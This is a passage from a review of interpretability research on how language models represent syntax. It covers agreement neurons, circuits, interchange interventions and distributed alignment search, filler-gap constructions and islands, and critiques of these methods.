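To detect biases like Model B's, Finlayson and colleagues also computed the margin separately for singular and plural subjects. In GPT-2 Medium, the margin was larger for plural subjects in every structure. They suggest that the model treats the plural verb as a default, perhaps because plural verbs have no ending in English. This fits the preference for plural verbs that Lakretz and colleagues found when they tested Transformers on nested sentences.

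Adverbs raised the total effect, even though they put the verb further from its subject. They made both verb forms more likely, but the correct one more so, probably because an adverb after a subject signals that a verb is coming. The phrase "behind the cars" lowered the effect, though it has as many words as "openly and deliberately".

### Two patterns across the layers

Finlayson and colleagues analyzed indirect effects using the 5% of neurons in each layer with the largest effects. In GPT-2, the effects kept growing toward the top layers when the verb came right after the subject. When anything separated the subject and verb, even one adverb, the effects peaked in the lowest layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. Transformer-XL showed the same two patterns. The researchers conclude that each model has two mechanisms for agreement, one of which is active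 only when the subject and verb are adjacent.

A single mechanism might still produce both patterns. When the verb comes right after the subject, GPT-2 predicts it at the subject's own position, so the subject's number can stay there through all the layers. An adverb in between adds a step, because attention has to carry the number to a later position. Changing the subject's activations after that makes no difference.

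XLNet had only one pattern, similar to GPT-2's pattern for separated subjects. Finlayson and colleagues conjecture that this is because XLNet is trained to predict the words of a sentence in many different orders. In larger versions of GPT-2, the strongest neurons in each layer had smaller effects and the peaks extended over more layers. The overall shape stayed similar, so the larger models seem to handle agreement in much the same way but use more neurons to do it.

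The researchers also checked whether similar structures rely on the same neurons. They scored the similarity of each pair of structures by features such as the distance between subject and verb and the presence of a relative clause. They compared these scores with the overlap between the top 5% of neurons for each structure. In layer 21 of GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers, the overlap matched the scores well, but the match was weaker in the other layers. In Transformer-XL, whether the attractor was singular or plural mattered more than the kind of phrase it was in, which would be unexpected if the model grouped sentences by structure.

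### Five languages

Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, extended the method to French, German, Dutch and Finnish as well as English. They tested the multilingual autoregressive model XGLM, multilingual BERT, and a separate masked model for each language. The two patterns across layers appeared in every language.

A neuron that matters in "the woman observes" might respond to common word pairs rather than agreement. To check this, the researchers ran the same analysis on pairs such as "police officer" and "coaxial cable", swapping one word and measuring the effect on the next. They also tested nouns with typical adjectives, as in "the apple is red". In English, the 30 strongest neurons for each agreement structure overlapped considerably with the 30 strongest for other agreement structures, but almost not at all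 with those for these controls.

Grammar explains only part of the overlap. When the researchers replaced words like "managers" and "observe" with shorter, more common ones like "cats" and "see", many of the top neurons stayed the same, but far from all of them did. Some of the neurons therefore respond partly to particular words.

For every structure, XGLM's top neurons overlapped across languages significantly more than chance would predict, but most of its agreement neurons were specific to one language. In multilingual BERT, the overlap was rarely significant. All the languages tested use the Latin alphabet, and four of the five are Indo-European, so XGLM's result may not extend to less similar languages. The method also requires single-token subjects and verbs, which excludes rarer words.

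Mueller and colleagues also claim that behavioral tests probably underestimate how sensitive masked models are to syntax. They changed neurons in growing groups, starting with those that had the largest indirect effects and ending with all the neurons, which gives the total effect. For simple agreement in multilingual BERT, the effect rose to about 340 and then fell to nearly zero. In English, it peaked when they had changed 8.7% of the neurons. They conclude that some neurons strongly favor the right verb, but many more weakly favor the wrong one and cancel them out.

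The result shows that a weak preference in the output doesn't mean the information is missing inside the model. It is weaker evidence that behavioral tests underestimate the model, because the neurons that favor the wrong verb are also part of the model, and a behavioral test measures the combined effect of all the neurons. The peak also comes from selecting neurons for their large effects and changing only those, which may put the model in a state that no real sentence would produce. A total effect near zero doesn't imply low accuracy either. A model that preferred the right verb 2 to 1 after both singular and plural subjects would have a total effect of only 3 but would score 100%.

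### Removing number from BERT

Instead of swapping a number, one can try to erase it. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, did this with the 12-layer version of BERT and the Wikipedia sentences from the 2016 agreement test. They trained a linear probe to tell singular from plural and then removed from the activations whatever the probe relied on. If h is the list of activations for a word and θ is the list of weights the probe multiplies it by, the new list is

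h′ = h − (θ·h / θ·θ) θ

where θ·h means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. After this step, θ·h′ is zero for every word, so the probe can no longer tell singular from plural. Another probe may still find number elsewhere in the list, so the researchers trained a new one and repeated the step until no linear probe succeeded. For nouns this took between 17 and 70 rounds, depending on the layer, in lists of 768 numbers.

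They did this in one layer at a time, either at the subject or at the hidden verb that BERT had to predict. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy BERT lost.

| Layer | Number removed at the subject | Number removed at the hidden verb |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 1 |
| 5 | 29 | 0 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |

Removing the same quantity of random information in these layers reduced performance by at most 1 point, so the losses come from removing number and not from general damage. BERT relies on the number information at the subject in the lower layers and at the verb in the upper ones. Yet probes could read the subject's number almost perfectly in every layer, so the activations at the subject still encode its number in layers 9 to 11, even though BERT no longer uses it there. Critics of probes had warned that a model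 can encode information without using it.

In layer 8, removing number at either position did little harm. Number must therefore be encoded either at both positions, so that one copy can replace the other, or at other words in the sentence. In a further experiment, Lasri and colleagues found that accuracy fell by about 10 points when they prevented the verb from attending to the subject, but by up to 40 when they prevented every word from attending to it. Much of the information evidently reaches the verb through other words.

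BERT also seems to store grammatical number differently for nouns and verbs. Its agreement did not get worse when the information that verb probes relied on was removed at the subject, or when the information that noun probes relied on was removed at the verb.

These results show that BERT uses the subject's number, but not that it uses sentence structure to find the subject. Most sentences in the 2016 test have no attractor, and in those sentences, a rule that uses the nearest noun would depend on the same information.

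### One head in Gemma, one head in Pythia

The studies so far located layers and groups of neurons. A circuit is a more specific account that identifies a small set of components and describes what each contributes. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) looked for one in Google's Gemma 2B, using English and Spanish sentences in which a relative clause separates the subject from a form of "be" or "have". They ran the model on one sentence, replaced a single component's output with its output from the sentence with the opposite subject number, and measured how far the prediction moved toward the other verb form.

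The seventh attention head in layer 13 had the largest effect in both languages. Its outputs for singular and plural subjects differed mainly along a single direction, a fixed list of numbers that the head adds for a plural subject and subtracts for a singular one. Neurons in later steps respond to this signal, including neuron 2069 in the same layer, which raises the probability of words like "are" and "were" when its value is positive and of words like "is" and "has" when it is negative.

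The researchers then took the direction they had found in English and added it to the head's output on Spanish sentences. Adding it strongly enough changed the model's predictions from singular verbs to plural ones, and subtracting it did the opposite. The model's other likely words stayed mostly the same, so the change didn't simply disrupt the model. This is stronger evidence of a shared representation than overlapping neurons are, because a signal from one language changes the verb's number in the other.

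Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B each have a head with a similar role, although in Gemma 2 2B the English direction completely reversed only the plural predictions in Spanish. The study covers only one family of models and two related languages. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores*, a later study from 2026, suggests that the findings are not specific to Gemma. It found that six models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, also represent number along a single axis.

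In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) compared the important heads across 29 languages in five model families. Languages whose verbs change with the subject had more similar heads than languages whose verbs don't. English was closer to the first group when the verb needed its third-person "-s" than when it didn't. However, the prompts took the form "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he", and a model may handle such an exercise differently from an ordinary sentence.

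*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev et al., 2026) traces a circuit in Pythia-1b, a one-billion-parameter model whose developers saved copies throughout training. The final circuit has one attention head and 18 neurons. Ten neurons at the subject respond strongly to plural nouns, the head carries the signal to the position before the verb, and eight neurons there adjust the probabilities of the verb forms.

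When Yao and colleagues replaced the circuit's activations with their averages, this removed 78% of the model's preference for the right verb. Replacing them with activations from the sentence with the opposite number produced 83% of the change that swapping the subject itself would. The researchers had found the circuit using sentences like "the key to the cabinet is", but both figures stayed at 73% or higher with relative clauses and with real sentences from Wikipedia. The circuit failed on sentences with an added adverb. They also made several judgment calls in choosing its components, and other parts of the model carry some of the same information.

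The circuit explains how number gets from the subject to the verb, but not how the head picks out the subject when an attractor is also available. Knowing how the head makes that choice would show whether the model uses structure. Pythia-1b's remaining errors occurred when the other noun differed in number from the subject.

Pythia-1b learned agreement within the first 2% of training and kept an accuracy of about 95% or more, but the attention heads it relied on changed. Two heads in layer 15 carried most of the information at first, and a head in layer 13 later became the most important. Yao and colleagues also followed ten training runs of a smaller Pythia model. In every run, the set of three most important heads changed between early training and the end. A model's mechanism can therefore change while its scores stay nearly constant, and a circuit found in one copy of a model may not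 be there in another.

### Do different kinds of agreement share units?

English has other kinds of agreement besides subject-verb agreement. "This" becomes "these" before a plural noun, and "herself" must match the person it refers to. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, tested whether the different kinds of agreement share units in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each of BLiMP's 67 contrasts, they found the 1% of units whose activations at the last word differed most in size between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

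Repeating the search on different sentences with the same contrast gave largely the same units, with an average overlap of 63% to 95% depending on the contrast. Setting the units to zero lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. But the effect ranged from 20.9 points in Gemma to 0.8 in DeepSeek, where the selected units seem to matter very little.

The units selected by tests of the same kind of agreement overlapped by an average of 69% for determiners and nouns, 40% for subjects and verbs, and 23% for words like "herself". The overlap was 15% to 23% between different kinds of agreement, and 6% to 8% between agreement and other grammar. Different kinds of agreement therefore share some units, but "the same units" in the title is an overstatement, because most of the selected units differ.

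The overlap may not be purely grammatical either. As a control, the researchers replaced nouns or verbs to make the sentences odd but still grammatical. The units that responded to these changes overlapped by 13% with the agreement units, not far below the overlap between different kinds of agreement. The researchers also measured activations at the end of the sentence, after any mistake had occurred, so they may have found units that react to an error rather than units that determine the verb.

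In Gemma, English and Russian agreement shared about 10% of their units, and English and Chinese about 2%. Across 57 languages, those with more similar syntax tended to share more units for subject-verb agreement. These overlaps don't show that the shared units have the same function. A more direct test would be to disable the units for subject-verb agreement and see whether the model also starts making mistakes with "this" and "these".

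### Results that depend on the method

A critic could object that a component's importance depends on which sentences researchers use and how they change the component. The dependence on sentence choice is partly built into the method. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that swapping activations between two inputs finds only components that respond to the difference between them. A neuron that signals "a verb comes next" may have the same value after "key" and "keys". Its indirect effect would then be zero, even if the model couldn't produce a verb without it.

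The results also depend on the kind of intervention. When Finlayson and colleagues swapped the subject's number in GPT-2 Small, they found no consistent pattern among the attention heads. When they set heads to zero instead, one head in the lowest layer stood out in every structure. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that zero is an arbitrary value that can put a model in an unusual state. Replacing a head's output with an average, or with its value from another sentence, removes only what varies between the sentences. Setting it to zero also removes what they have in common, so that head may provide something that every sentence needs and that has nothing to do with number.

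Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated their ablations, setting units to an overall average instead of zero. The loss from the selected units was similar, at 7.9 points, but the loss from random units rose from 1.7 to 5.8, so most of the apparent difference disappeared. The difference also shrank when they disabled 5% of the units, with losses of 15.2 points for selected units and 12.7 for random ones.

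Two sound interventions can give conflicting results when a model has redundant parts. Suppose that each of two heads adds 3 to a score when the subject is plural and 0 when it is singular, and that the model chooses "are" if the total is above 2. Giving one head its plural value in a singular sentence raises the total from 0 to 3, so the model switches to "are". Setting one head to zero in a plural sentence lowers the total from 6 to 3, so the model still chooses "are". The head therefore looks decisive in the first experiment and unnecessary in the second. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that this can happen in a simplified model, and BERT's layer 8 may be a real example.

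Automatic searches for circuits are another source of disagreement. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared two search methods on six tasks, such as addition and answering science questions. On average, only 23% of the heads and feed-forward blocks that either method selected for a task appeared in both circuits. Circuits that the same method found for two different tasks overlapped more, at 56%. Disabling another task's circuit often reduced performance on a task about as much as disabling that task's own circuit. None of the tasks involved agreement, but the results show why controls like Mueller and colleagues' word pairs are necessary.

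The objection means that one experiment isn't enough to call a component "the agreement neuron." It doesn't make the findings arbitrary, any more than a score on minimal pairs is arbitrary because it depends on the pairs. An indirect effect measures the result of a particular change in particular sentences, and the finding is more general if other sentences and interventions give similar results. By this standard, the circuits in Gemma and Pythia have better support than the two mechanisms in GPT-2 or the shared units for different kinds of agreement. The Gemma signal changed verbs in a second language, and the Pythia circuit passed two different tests on several kinds of sentences.

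## Swapping internal states between sentences

### One direction instead of one neuron

An interchange intervention replaces part of a model's internal state on one sentence with its state on another. Finlayson and colleagues swapped the values of single neurons this way to see which ones affect agreement. But a model may spread a piece of information over so many neurons that no single one carries much of it. In that case, researchers can use the same method to swap the value along a direction, which is a weighted sum of all the numbers at one point in the model.

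Take these two beginnings:

- I know that the man liked ...
- I know who the man liked ...

"I know that the man liked" needs an object, such as "him". "I know who the man liked" can end with a period because "who" is already the object. The model may store a value that records whether a filler such as "who" has not yet been matched to a gap. If so, copying that value from the second sentence into the first should make the model predict a period after "liked", even though the words of the first sentence haven't changed.

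Researchers call the sentence they change the base and the sentence they copy from the source. Let b and s be the model's lists of numbers for these sentences at the same word and layer. The direction a is a list of weights of the same length, whose squares add up to 1. The intervention replaces b with

b′ = b + (a·s − a·b) a

where a·s and a·b are the source's and the base's values along a. The new list has the source's value along a and keeps the base's values in every direction at right angles to a. The model then computes the rest as usual.

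In an invented example, the lists have only two numbers and a = (0.8, 0.6). Suppose the log odds of a period over "him" (the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) equal the sum of the two numbers minus 5.5.

| | State | Log odds of a period over "him" |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 2 | −2.5 |
| Source | 6, 2 | 2.5 |
| Base with the source's value along a | 4.2, 4.4 | 3.1 |

Before the swap, "him" is about 12 times as probable as a period. After the swap, the period is more probable, as the hypothesis predicts. But the second number, which was 2 in both sentences, has risen to 4.4, and the preference for a period is stronger than in the source sentence.

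Distributed alignment search finds the direction a by training. It starts from a random direction, does the swap on many pairs, and adjusts the direction to make the source's continuation more probable, without changing the model. Since nobody knows in advance where the information is, researchers usually train a separate direction for every layer and word position, then test each one on new pairs.

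*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced the method and reported perfect matches for two simple logical relations, equality and entailment between words. Closer inspection showed that the representation of entailment could be split into information about which words were present. Even a perfect match can therefore have a less abstract explanation than the one the researchers had in mind.

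### Turning test suites into interventions

In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) compared seven other ways to choose a direction, using 29 grammatical tasks. They adapted 28 of the tasks from SyntaxGym, a collection of behavioral test suites like those of Hu, Gauthier and colleagues.

Unlike a minimal-pair test, an intervention needs two grammatical sentences with different continuations, such as "the author near the senators is" and "the authors near the senators are". Arora and colleagues therefore kept only the grammatical sentences from the suites. Each suite had fewer than 50 items, so they turned the items into templates that could generate 400 training pairs and 100 test pairs per task.

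They measured the change in log odds, which is 3.1 − (−2.5) = 5.6 in the example above. For each layer they took the part of the sentence where the change was largest, then averaged these changes over layers. The table gives the results for Pythia-1b, one of the nine Pythia models they tested, which range from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

| Method | How it chooses the direction | Score | Selectivity |
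|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | makes the source's continuation more probable | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe | separates the two kinds of sentence | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference in means | subtracts one kind's average activations from the other's | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| k-means | splits the activations into two clusters | 2.13 | 1.85 |
| Principal component analysis | follows the largest variation in the activations | 2.07 | 1.78 |
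| Linear discriminant analysis | adjusts the difference in means for the spread of the activations | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Random direction | by chance | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Distributed alignment search had the highest score in all nine models. But it is the only method whose training uses the model's output, so it may simply be good at changing that output. To check this, Arora and colleagues adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. They replaced the two continuations with arbitrary words, so that "he" became "dog" and "she" became "give". No model has a grammatical mechanism for choosing between "dog" and "give" here, yet distributed alignment search could still switch the output from one to the other.

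Selectivity is again the score minus the result on the arbitrary task, and it can exceed the score because some directions shift the model's output on that task the wrong way. By this measure, the linear probe did better than distributed alignment search in all six models with 160 million parameters or more. Distributed alignment search even found effects in an untrained model. Arora and colleagues note that *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) had already reported substantial effects in untrained models, using a variant of the method.

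The results also show where in a sentence the information is at each layer, which accuracy scores can't show. "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" can continue with "any", but "the athlete that loved the ministers has landed" can't. In Pythia-1b, the effect of "no" passed to "that" in the early layers, to "has" in the middle layers and to "landed" in the later ones. Copies of the model saved during training suggest that it first learned to carry the information straight to the end of the sentence and added the intermediate steps later. Linear probes mostly found the information in the same places, so this result doesn't depend only on the method that trains on the model's output.

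### Seven constructions

Linguists group many English constructions together because each contains a filler and a gap. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) tested whether language models also treat them alike. Each row of the table gives a pair of sentence beginnings, with the expected next word or punctuation mark in parentheses.

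| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Question after "know" | I know who the man liked (.) | I know that the man liked (him) |
| Question after "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked (.) | I wonder if the man liked (him) |
| Direct question | Who did the man like (?) | Did the man like (him) |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked (was) | The boy and the man liked (him) |
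| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked (.) | It was clear that the man liked (the boy) |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked (was) | That the man liked (it) |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked (.) | Actually, the man liked (the boy) |

Suppose a model gets every pair right in all seven constructions. It may have one mechanism that detects a filler and keeps track of it until the gap, or seven unrelated rules, such as "after 'it was the boy that', leave out the object". Testing it on more sentences of the same kinds wouldn't show which it has, because either would produce the right answers.

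Retraining offers some behavioral evidence of whether constructions share a mechanism, because if they do, extra training on one should improve performance on the others. A 2024 experiment that Boguraev and colleagues describe found little such benefit in LSTMs. But this kind of experiment shows how training on one construction affects the others, rather than what a trained model computes.

Researchers can test a trained model directly by intervening on its internal states. They learn a direction from questions like "I know who the man liked" and use it to swap internal values between clefts. If the model had learned seven unrelated rules, one for each construction, we would not expect the direction to have any particular effect on clefts. Boguraev and colleagues ran this test on three Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. In one experiment, they learned the direction from six constructions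 and tested it on the seventh.

They compared the effects with two controls. One was subject-verb agreement across a similar distance, which involves no gap. The other was the choice between a period and an object after verbs like "ran" and "liked". This control has the same continuations as many filler-gap pairs, but the verb determines the choice rather than a filler. A direction that merely made periods more likely should work on this control too.

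In sentences with a single clause, the directions had significantly larger effects on other filler-gap constructions than on either control at every word position. This is good evidence that the constructions share some internal machinery, though the effects varied in several ways:

- Effects were larger when the fillers in the training and test sentences were both animate ("who") or both inanimate ("what").
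- Rarer constructions tended to benefit more from directions learned on other constructions. Directions learned on frequent constructions worked somewhat better elsewhere, but this trend was weak.
- Directions from short sentences worked poorly in the middle of sentences with two clauses, though they worked again by the final verb.

Boguraev and colleagues conclude that models develop robust mechanisms for frequent constructions and reuse them for similar rare ones. They suggest that such findings could motivate changes to linguistic theory, since standard accounts of English filler-gap dependencies give animacy no important role.

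This is a reasonable source of hypotheses, but the evidence for these details is thin. The frequency trend rests on seven constructions, and two don't fit it well. Relative clauses are the most frequent construction but help others little, and topicalization is rare but gets little help. Boguraev and colleagues say both are exceptions because they don't resemble the other constructions, but they offered this explanation after seeing the results. Animacy also changes the words, from "who" to "what" and from "him" to "it", so the model may be responding to particular words. The researchers themselves compare the effect with a finding in people, who reuse a sentence structure more readily when its words are repeated.

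### Three attention heads

The states that Boguraev and colleagues changed combine the output of many components, so two constructions could look alike in those states even if different attention heads process them. Kumon and Yanaka (2026) therefore swapped the complete outputs of individual heads and other components in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, a method that requires no training. They used the same seven constructions with a larger vocabulary and more varied continuations, and tested Pythia models and Google's Gemma 3.

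In Pythia 1B, the same three middle-layer heads, two in one layer and the third two layers later, carried most of the information to the final word in all seven constructions. The larger models and Gemma also had a small set of heads shared across constructions. In Pythia, questions after "know" reached their final pattern early in training and the much rarer pseudo-clefts took longer, but both ended up with the same mechanism. Frequency here affected how quickly the mechanism developed more than which mechanism developed.

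Kumon and Yanaka got a different result for words like "any" and "ever". They tested eight contexts that allow these words, including "no", "if", "only" and superlatives, and found that the important components varied from context to context. A model can evidently handle these contexts without one shared mechanism, even though linguists have proposed single rules to cover them.

The researchers also multiplied the output of the three heads by up to 1.5 and retested the model on BLiMP. Accuracy on filler-gap pairs generally rose unless it was already near its maximum. It also rose for islands, quantifiers and agreement across an attractor, so the heads may carry several kinds of structural information. This is compatible with the weak transfer from filler-gap constructions to agreement in the 2025 study, because one head can carry different information along different directions.

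Kumon and Yanaka also compared their method, swapping whole outputs, with distributed alignment search. When the test sentences used the same vocabulary and template as the training sentences, the directions learned by the search had large effects in some places. When the test sentences used an entirely different vocabulary and another template for the same construction, the effects fluctuated and often failed to generalize, while swapping whole outputs gave a consistent pattern. The learned directions had apparently been fitted to features of the training sentences. Boguraev and colleagues' templates shared many words and continuations, so part of the transfer between their constructions may depend on this overlap.

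### Learning from a child's share of text

The Pythia models learned from far more text than any child hears. To test a more realistic amount, *Filling in the Mechanisms* (Desai and Nair, 2026) used a small GPT-2-style model trained on the BabyLM corpus, which includes speech to children, conversations and simplified Wikipedia articles. The corpus contains about 100 million words, roughly as many as an English-speaking child has heard by the age of 12.

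Desai and Nair trained directions on direct questions and on topicalization, which is almost absent from speech to children. The table shows the largest effects, in log odds, after training on the full 100 million words.

| Direction learned from | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalization |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.6 | 6.2 |
| Topicalization | 7.8 | 9.8 |

The directions transferred in both cases but worked better within a single construction. The rare construction helped the common one more than the reverse, contrary to what Desai and Nair had expected. This difference disappeared when the model trained for longer, so it may occur only early in learning.

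For questions, the effect was about 0.8 after 1 million words and about 3 after 10 million, and it exceeded 8 only after about 50 million. Children seem to notice filler-gap dependencies at about 18 months, and the corpus designers estimate the input of children aged 2 to 5 at about 10 million words. The researchers conclude that children need some built-in bias toward linguistic structure.

The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The model had probably read its first 10 million words only once, and more passes over the same text might have taught it more. It also had only text, while children hear speech in situations they can see and take part in. Desai and Nair took their thresholds for weak and strong effects from other models in CausalGym, and an effect of 3 in one model may not mean the same thing in another. The results show that this model needed much more text than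 children seem to need, but they do not show why.

### Fifteen languages

Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that a signal from English could change whether Gemma made Spanish verbs singular or plural. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, extended this kind of test to 15 languages and four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. They tested subject-verb agreement, filler-gap dependencies and the gender of pronouns, as in "Mary lied because she", though not every language has all three.

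Directions learned in one language affected the same phenomenon in other languages significantly more than they affected the controls. Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar, as measured by a database of syntactic features. This similarity predicted transfer better than language family did. Some languages showed a lot of transfer in both directions, and these tended to be the ones most similar to the rest.

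Languages with similar grammar also tend to share related words and pieces of words, and the study couldn't separate these influences. Shared pieces can't explain all of the transfer, because it exceeded the controls even between languages with different scripts. The results on hubs come from only 7 to 13 languages per phenomenon, and the pronoun test depends partly on knowing which names belong to men and women. Despite these limits, the interventions make it unlikely that the models use a separate mechanism for each of the 15 languages, a possibility that equal scores on a behavioral test couldn't rule out.

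### When a filler can't reach its gap

Islands are harder because the model has to do more than connect a filler to a gap. In "I know what she hates art and loves", the gap is inside one of two joined verb phrases, and most people find the sentence odd. Yet they accept "I know what she looked down and saw", which seems to have the same structure. In *Causal Drawbridges*, Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) studied 33 such phrases that people had rated from 1 to 7.

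They first tested 25 models with the two-by-two filler-gap design. Across phrases, the size of a model's interaction correlated with the human ratings at 0.54 to 0.80, so models share people's preferences to a considerable extent. This behavioral result does not show whether the models process the better sentences with the ordinary filler-gap mechanism or a special one.

The researchers then learned directions from ordinary questions, such as "I saw what she got", and applied them to the joined phrases in three small models. The directions worked best on the phrases where a model most clearly predicted a gap. This suggests that the models use one mechanism for all these sentences and that some phrases partly block it.

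To find what causes the blocking, Boguraev and Mahowald trained new directions to turn unacceptable phrases into acceptable ones. Phrases not used in training also fell roughly in order of acceptability along these directions. They then placed 100,000 short passages from old books along one direction in GPT-2's internal state at the word "and". Near the acceptable end, "and" often joined successive actions, as in "crept up and stolen". Near the other end, it joined things, as in "meat and bread". They hypothesize that the two uses of "and" are represented differently, the first more like "to" in "went to get".

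Linguists have proposed similar distinctions since 1967, but a difference of degree is a new version of the idea, and it could be tested on people. However, the direction might reflect little more than the kind of word that comes before "and". In the acceptable phrases the first verb usually has no object, so "and" tends to follow a word like "down" or "up", while in the unacceptable ones it follows a noun like "art". Boguraev and Mahowald acknowledge that they can't rule out such surface differences. Even a simple classifier that represents each word of the first phrase as a fixed list of numbers could separate all 16 of their clearest examples.

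### A part with more effect than the whole

The main objection to all these studies is that a method trained to change a model's output may create the effect that the studies attribute to the model. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show how this can happen. They compare changing the state along a learned direction with copying the source sentence's entire state at the same place. Copying involves no training, so its effect comes from the network itself.

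In the invented example, copying both numbers raises the log odds of a period by 5, from −2.5 to 2.5. Swapping only the value along the learned direction raises them by 5.6. Swapping only the value along the direction at right angles to it, (−0.6, 0.8), would lower them by 0.6, so the two effects add up to 5. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that the effects of the parts add up in this way approximately in general, so a part can have more effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. A training goal that keeps rewarding larger effects favors such parts. Swapping along (1, 0), the direction in which the two sentences actually differ, raises the log odds by exactly 5.

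They tested 14 models on 90 tasks, including the CausalGym tasks and Kumon and Yanaka's constructions. Copying the whole of the last internal state before the output has the same effect as replacing the whole sentence. Distributed alignment search on that state had a median effect 1.6 to 3 times as large, depending on the model. Its training goal was to make the source sentence's continuation as probable as possible. When they changed only that goal, training the method to match the effect of replacing the sentence, the median difference from that effect was 3%.

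Deeper inside six small models, distributed alignment search had a larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At a partly overlapping set of 4,300 places, it changed the output even though copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with one other part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, but they mean a successful swap doesn't by itself show that the network uses information at that place.

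The objection changes how to read CausalGym's ranking. In its published scores, distributed alignment search typically has two to three times the effect of copying the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that the released code mixes up the word positions of the base and source sentences, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. With the error corrected, linear probes and differences in means have nearly the same effect as copying the whole state, while distributed alignment search still has a larger one. It therefore ranks first more because of its training goal than because it gives a better account of the model. However, when Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the route from "no" to "any" in Pythia-1b with whole-state copying, they largely confirmed it.

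The controls in the filler-gap studies address different versions of the objection. Boguraev and Mahowald trained a second set of directions on the same pairs with the labels flipped and subtracted the effects of those directions, much as CausalGym did with arbitrary words. This control measures how much effect the method can produce without a matching mechanism. The multilingual study instead tested whether directions trained on real continuations also affected arbitrary words like "dog" and "run". Its test shows that a direction is specific to its task, but not how much of the direction's effect the training created. The 2025 study's control with "ran" and "liked" likewise rules out a general push toward periods, but not an inflated effect on filler-gap sentences.

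Transfer to a construction or language left out of training is harder to explain away, because the training never rewards an effect there. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the excess over the network's own effect often disappeared when the test pairs came from a different construction or template, but not when only the words were new. The multilingual study also found transfer to continuations not used in training, in agreement and filler-gap sentences.

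The exact amount of transfer is less certain. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald divided the effect on a new construction by the effect on the training constructions. If training inflates the effect on the training constructions, transfer will look weaker than it is, and if it inflates the effect on some constructions more than others, it could produce apparent differences between them. The findings on frequency and animacy depend on such differences, so they need a comparison with whole-state copying before anyone bases a linguistic theory on them.

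A swap can also change the output through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes directions that combine two parts, one that differs between the sentences but doesn't affect the output, and one that affects the output but normally stays the same. Swapping the value along the combined direction activates the second part. To test for this, researchers can remove the first part and repeat the swap. If the effect disappears, the original swap probably relied on such a pathway.

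More flexible methods would make the problem worse. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently powerful mapping can, under reasonable assumptions, match any neural network to any algorithm. Swapping along a single direction is far more restricted, so a successful swap is not trivial. But this method assumes that models store grammatical information along directions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends this assumption to some extent, noting that nobody had yet found a counterexample in a large pretrained language model.

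Evidence that English filler-gap constructions share a mechanism comes from more than learned directions. Without training anything, Kumon and Yanaka found that the model uses the same few attention heads in all seven constructions, and strengthening those heads improved its choices on sentences from a separate behavioral test.

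## When behavior is enough

Linguists conclude from behavior alone that English speakers know the agreement rule, so one can fairly ask why anyone should need other evidence to conclude the same about a language model.

### One standard or two

Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* that, with enough data on performance, researchers can infer an underlying formal structure, whether a brain or a neural network implements it. They think the approach linguists take to people "can be applied just as well" to language models.

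Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, defend a similar principle for mental capacities in general. They argue that, all else being equal, machines should meet the standards we apply to people and animals. They accept that a good score can mislead, and give the example of a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but scores at chance on other instructors' tests. The tutor begins to suspect cheating or memorized answers because of these further test results, without examining the student's brain.

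A student can pass a test by cheating or fail it because of anxiety, so psychologists are careful about inferring ability from success or inability from failure. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* notes that researchers studying language models almost always use this caution to discount successes and rarely to excuse failures. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the related mistake of scoring machines against an inflated view of human ability. Someone would make this mistake by treating a model's score of 90% on sentences like "the farmer near the parents smiles" as proof that it lacks the agreement rule, since people scored 85% in Marvin and Linzen's study.

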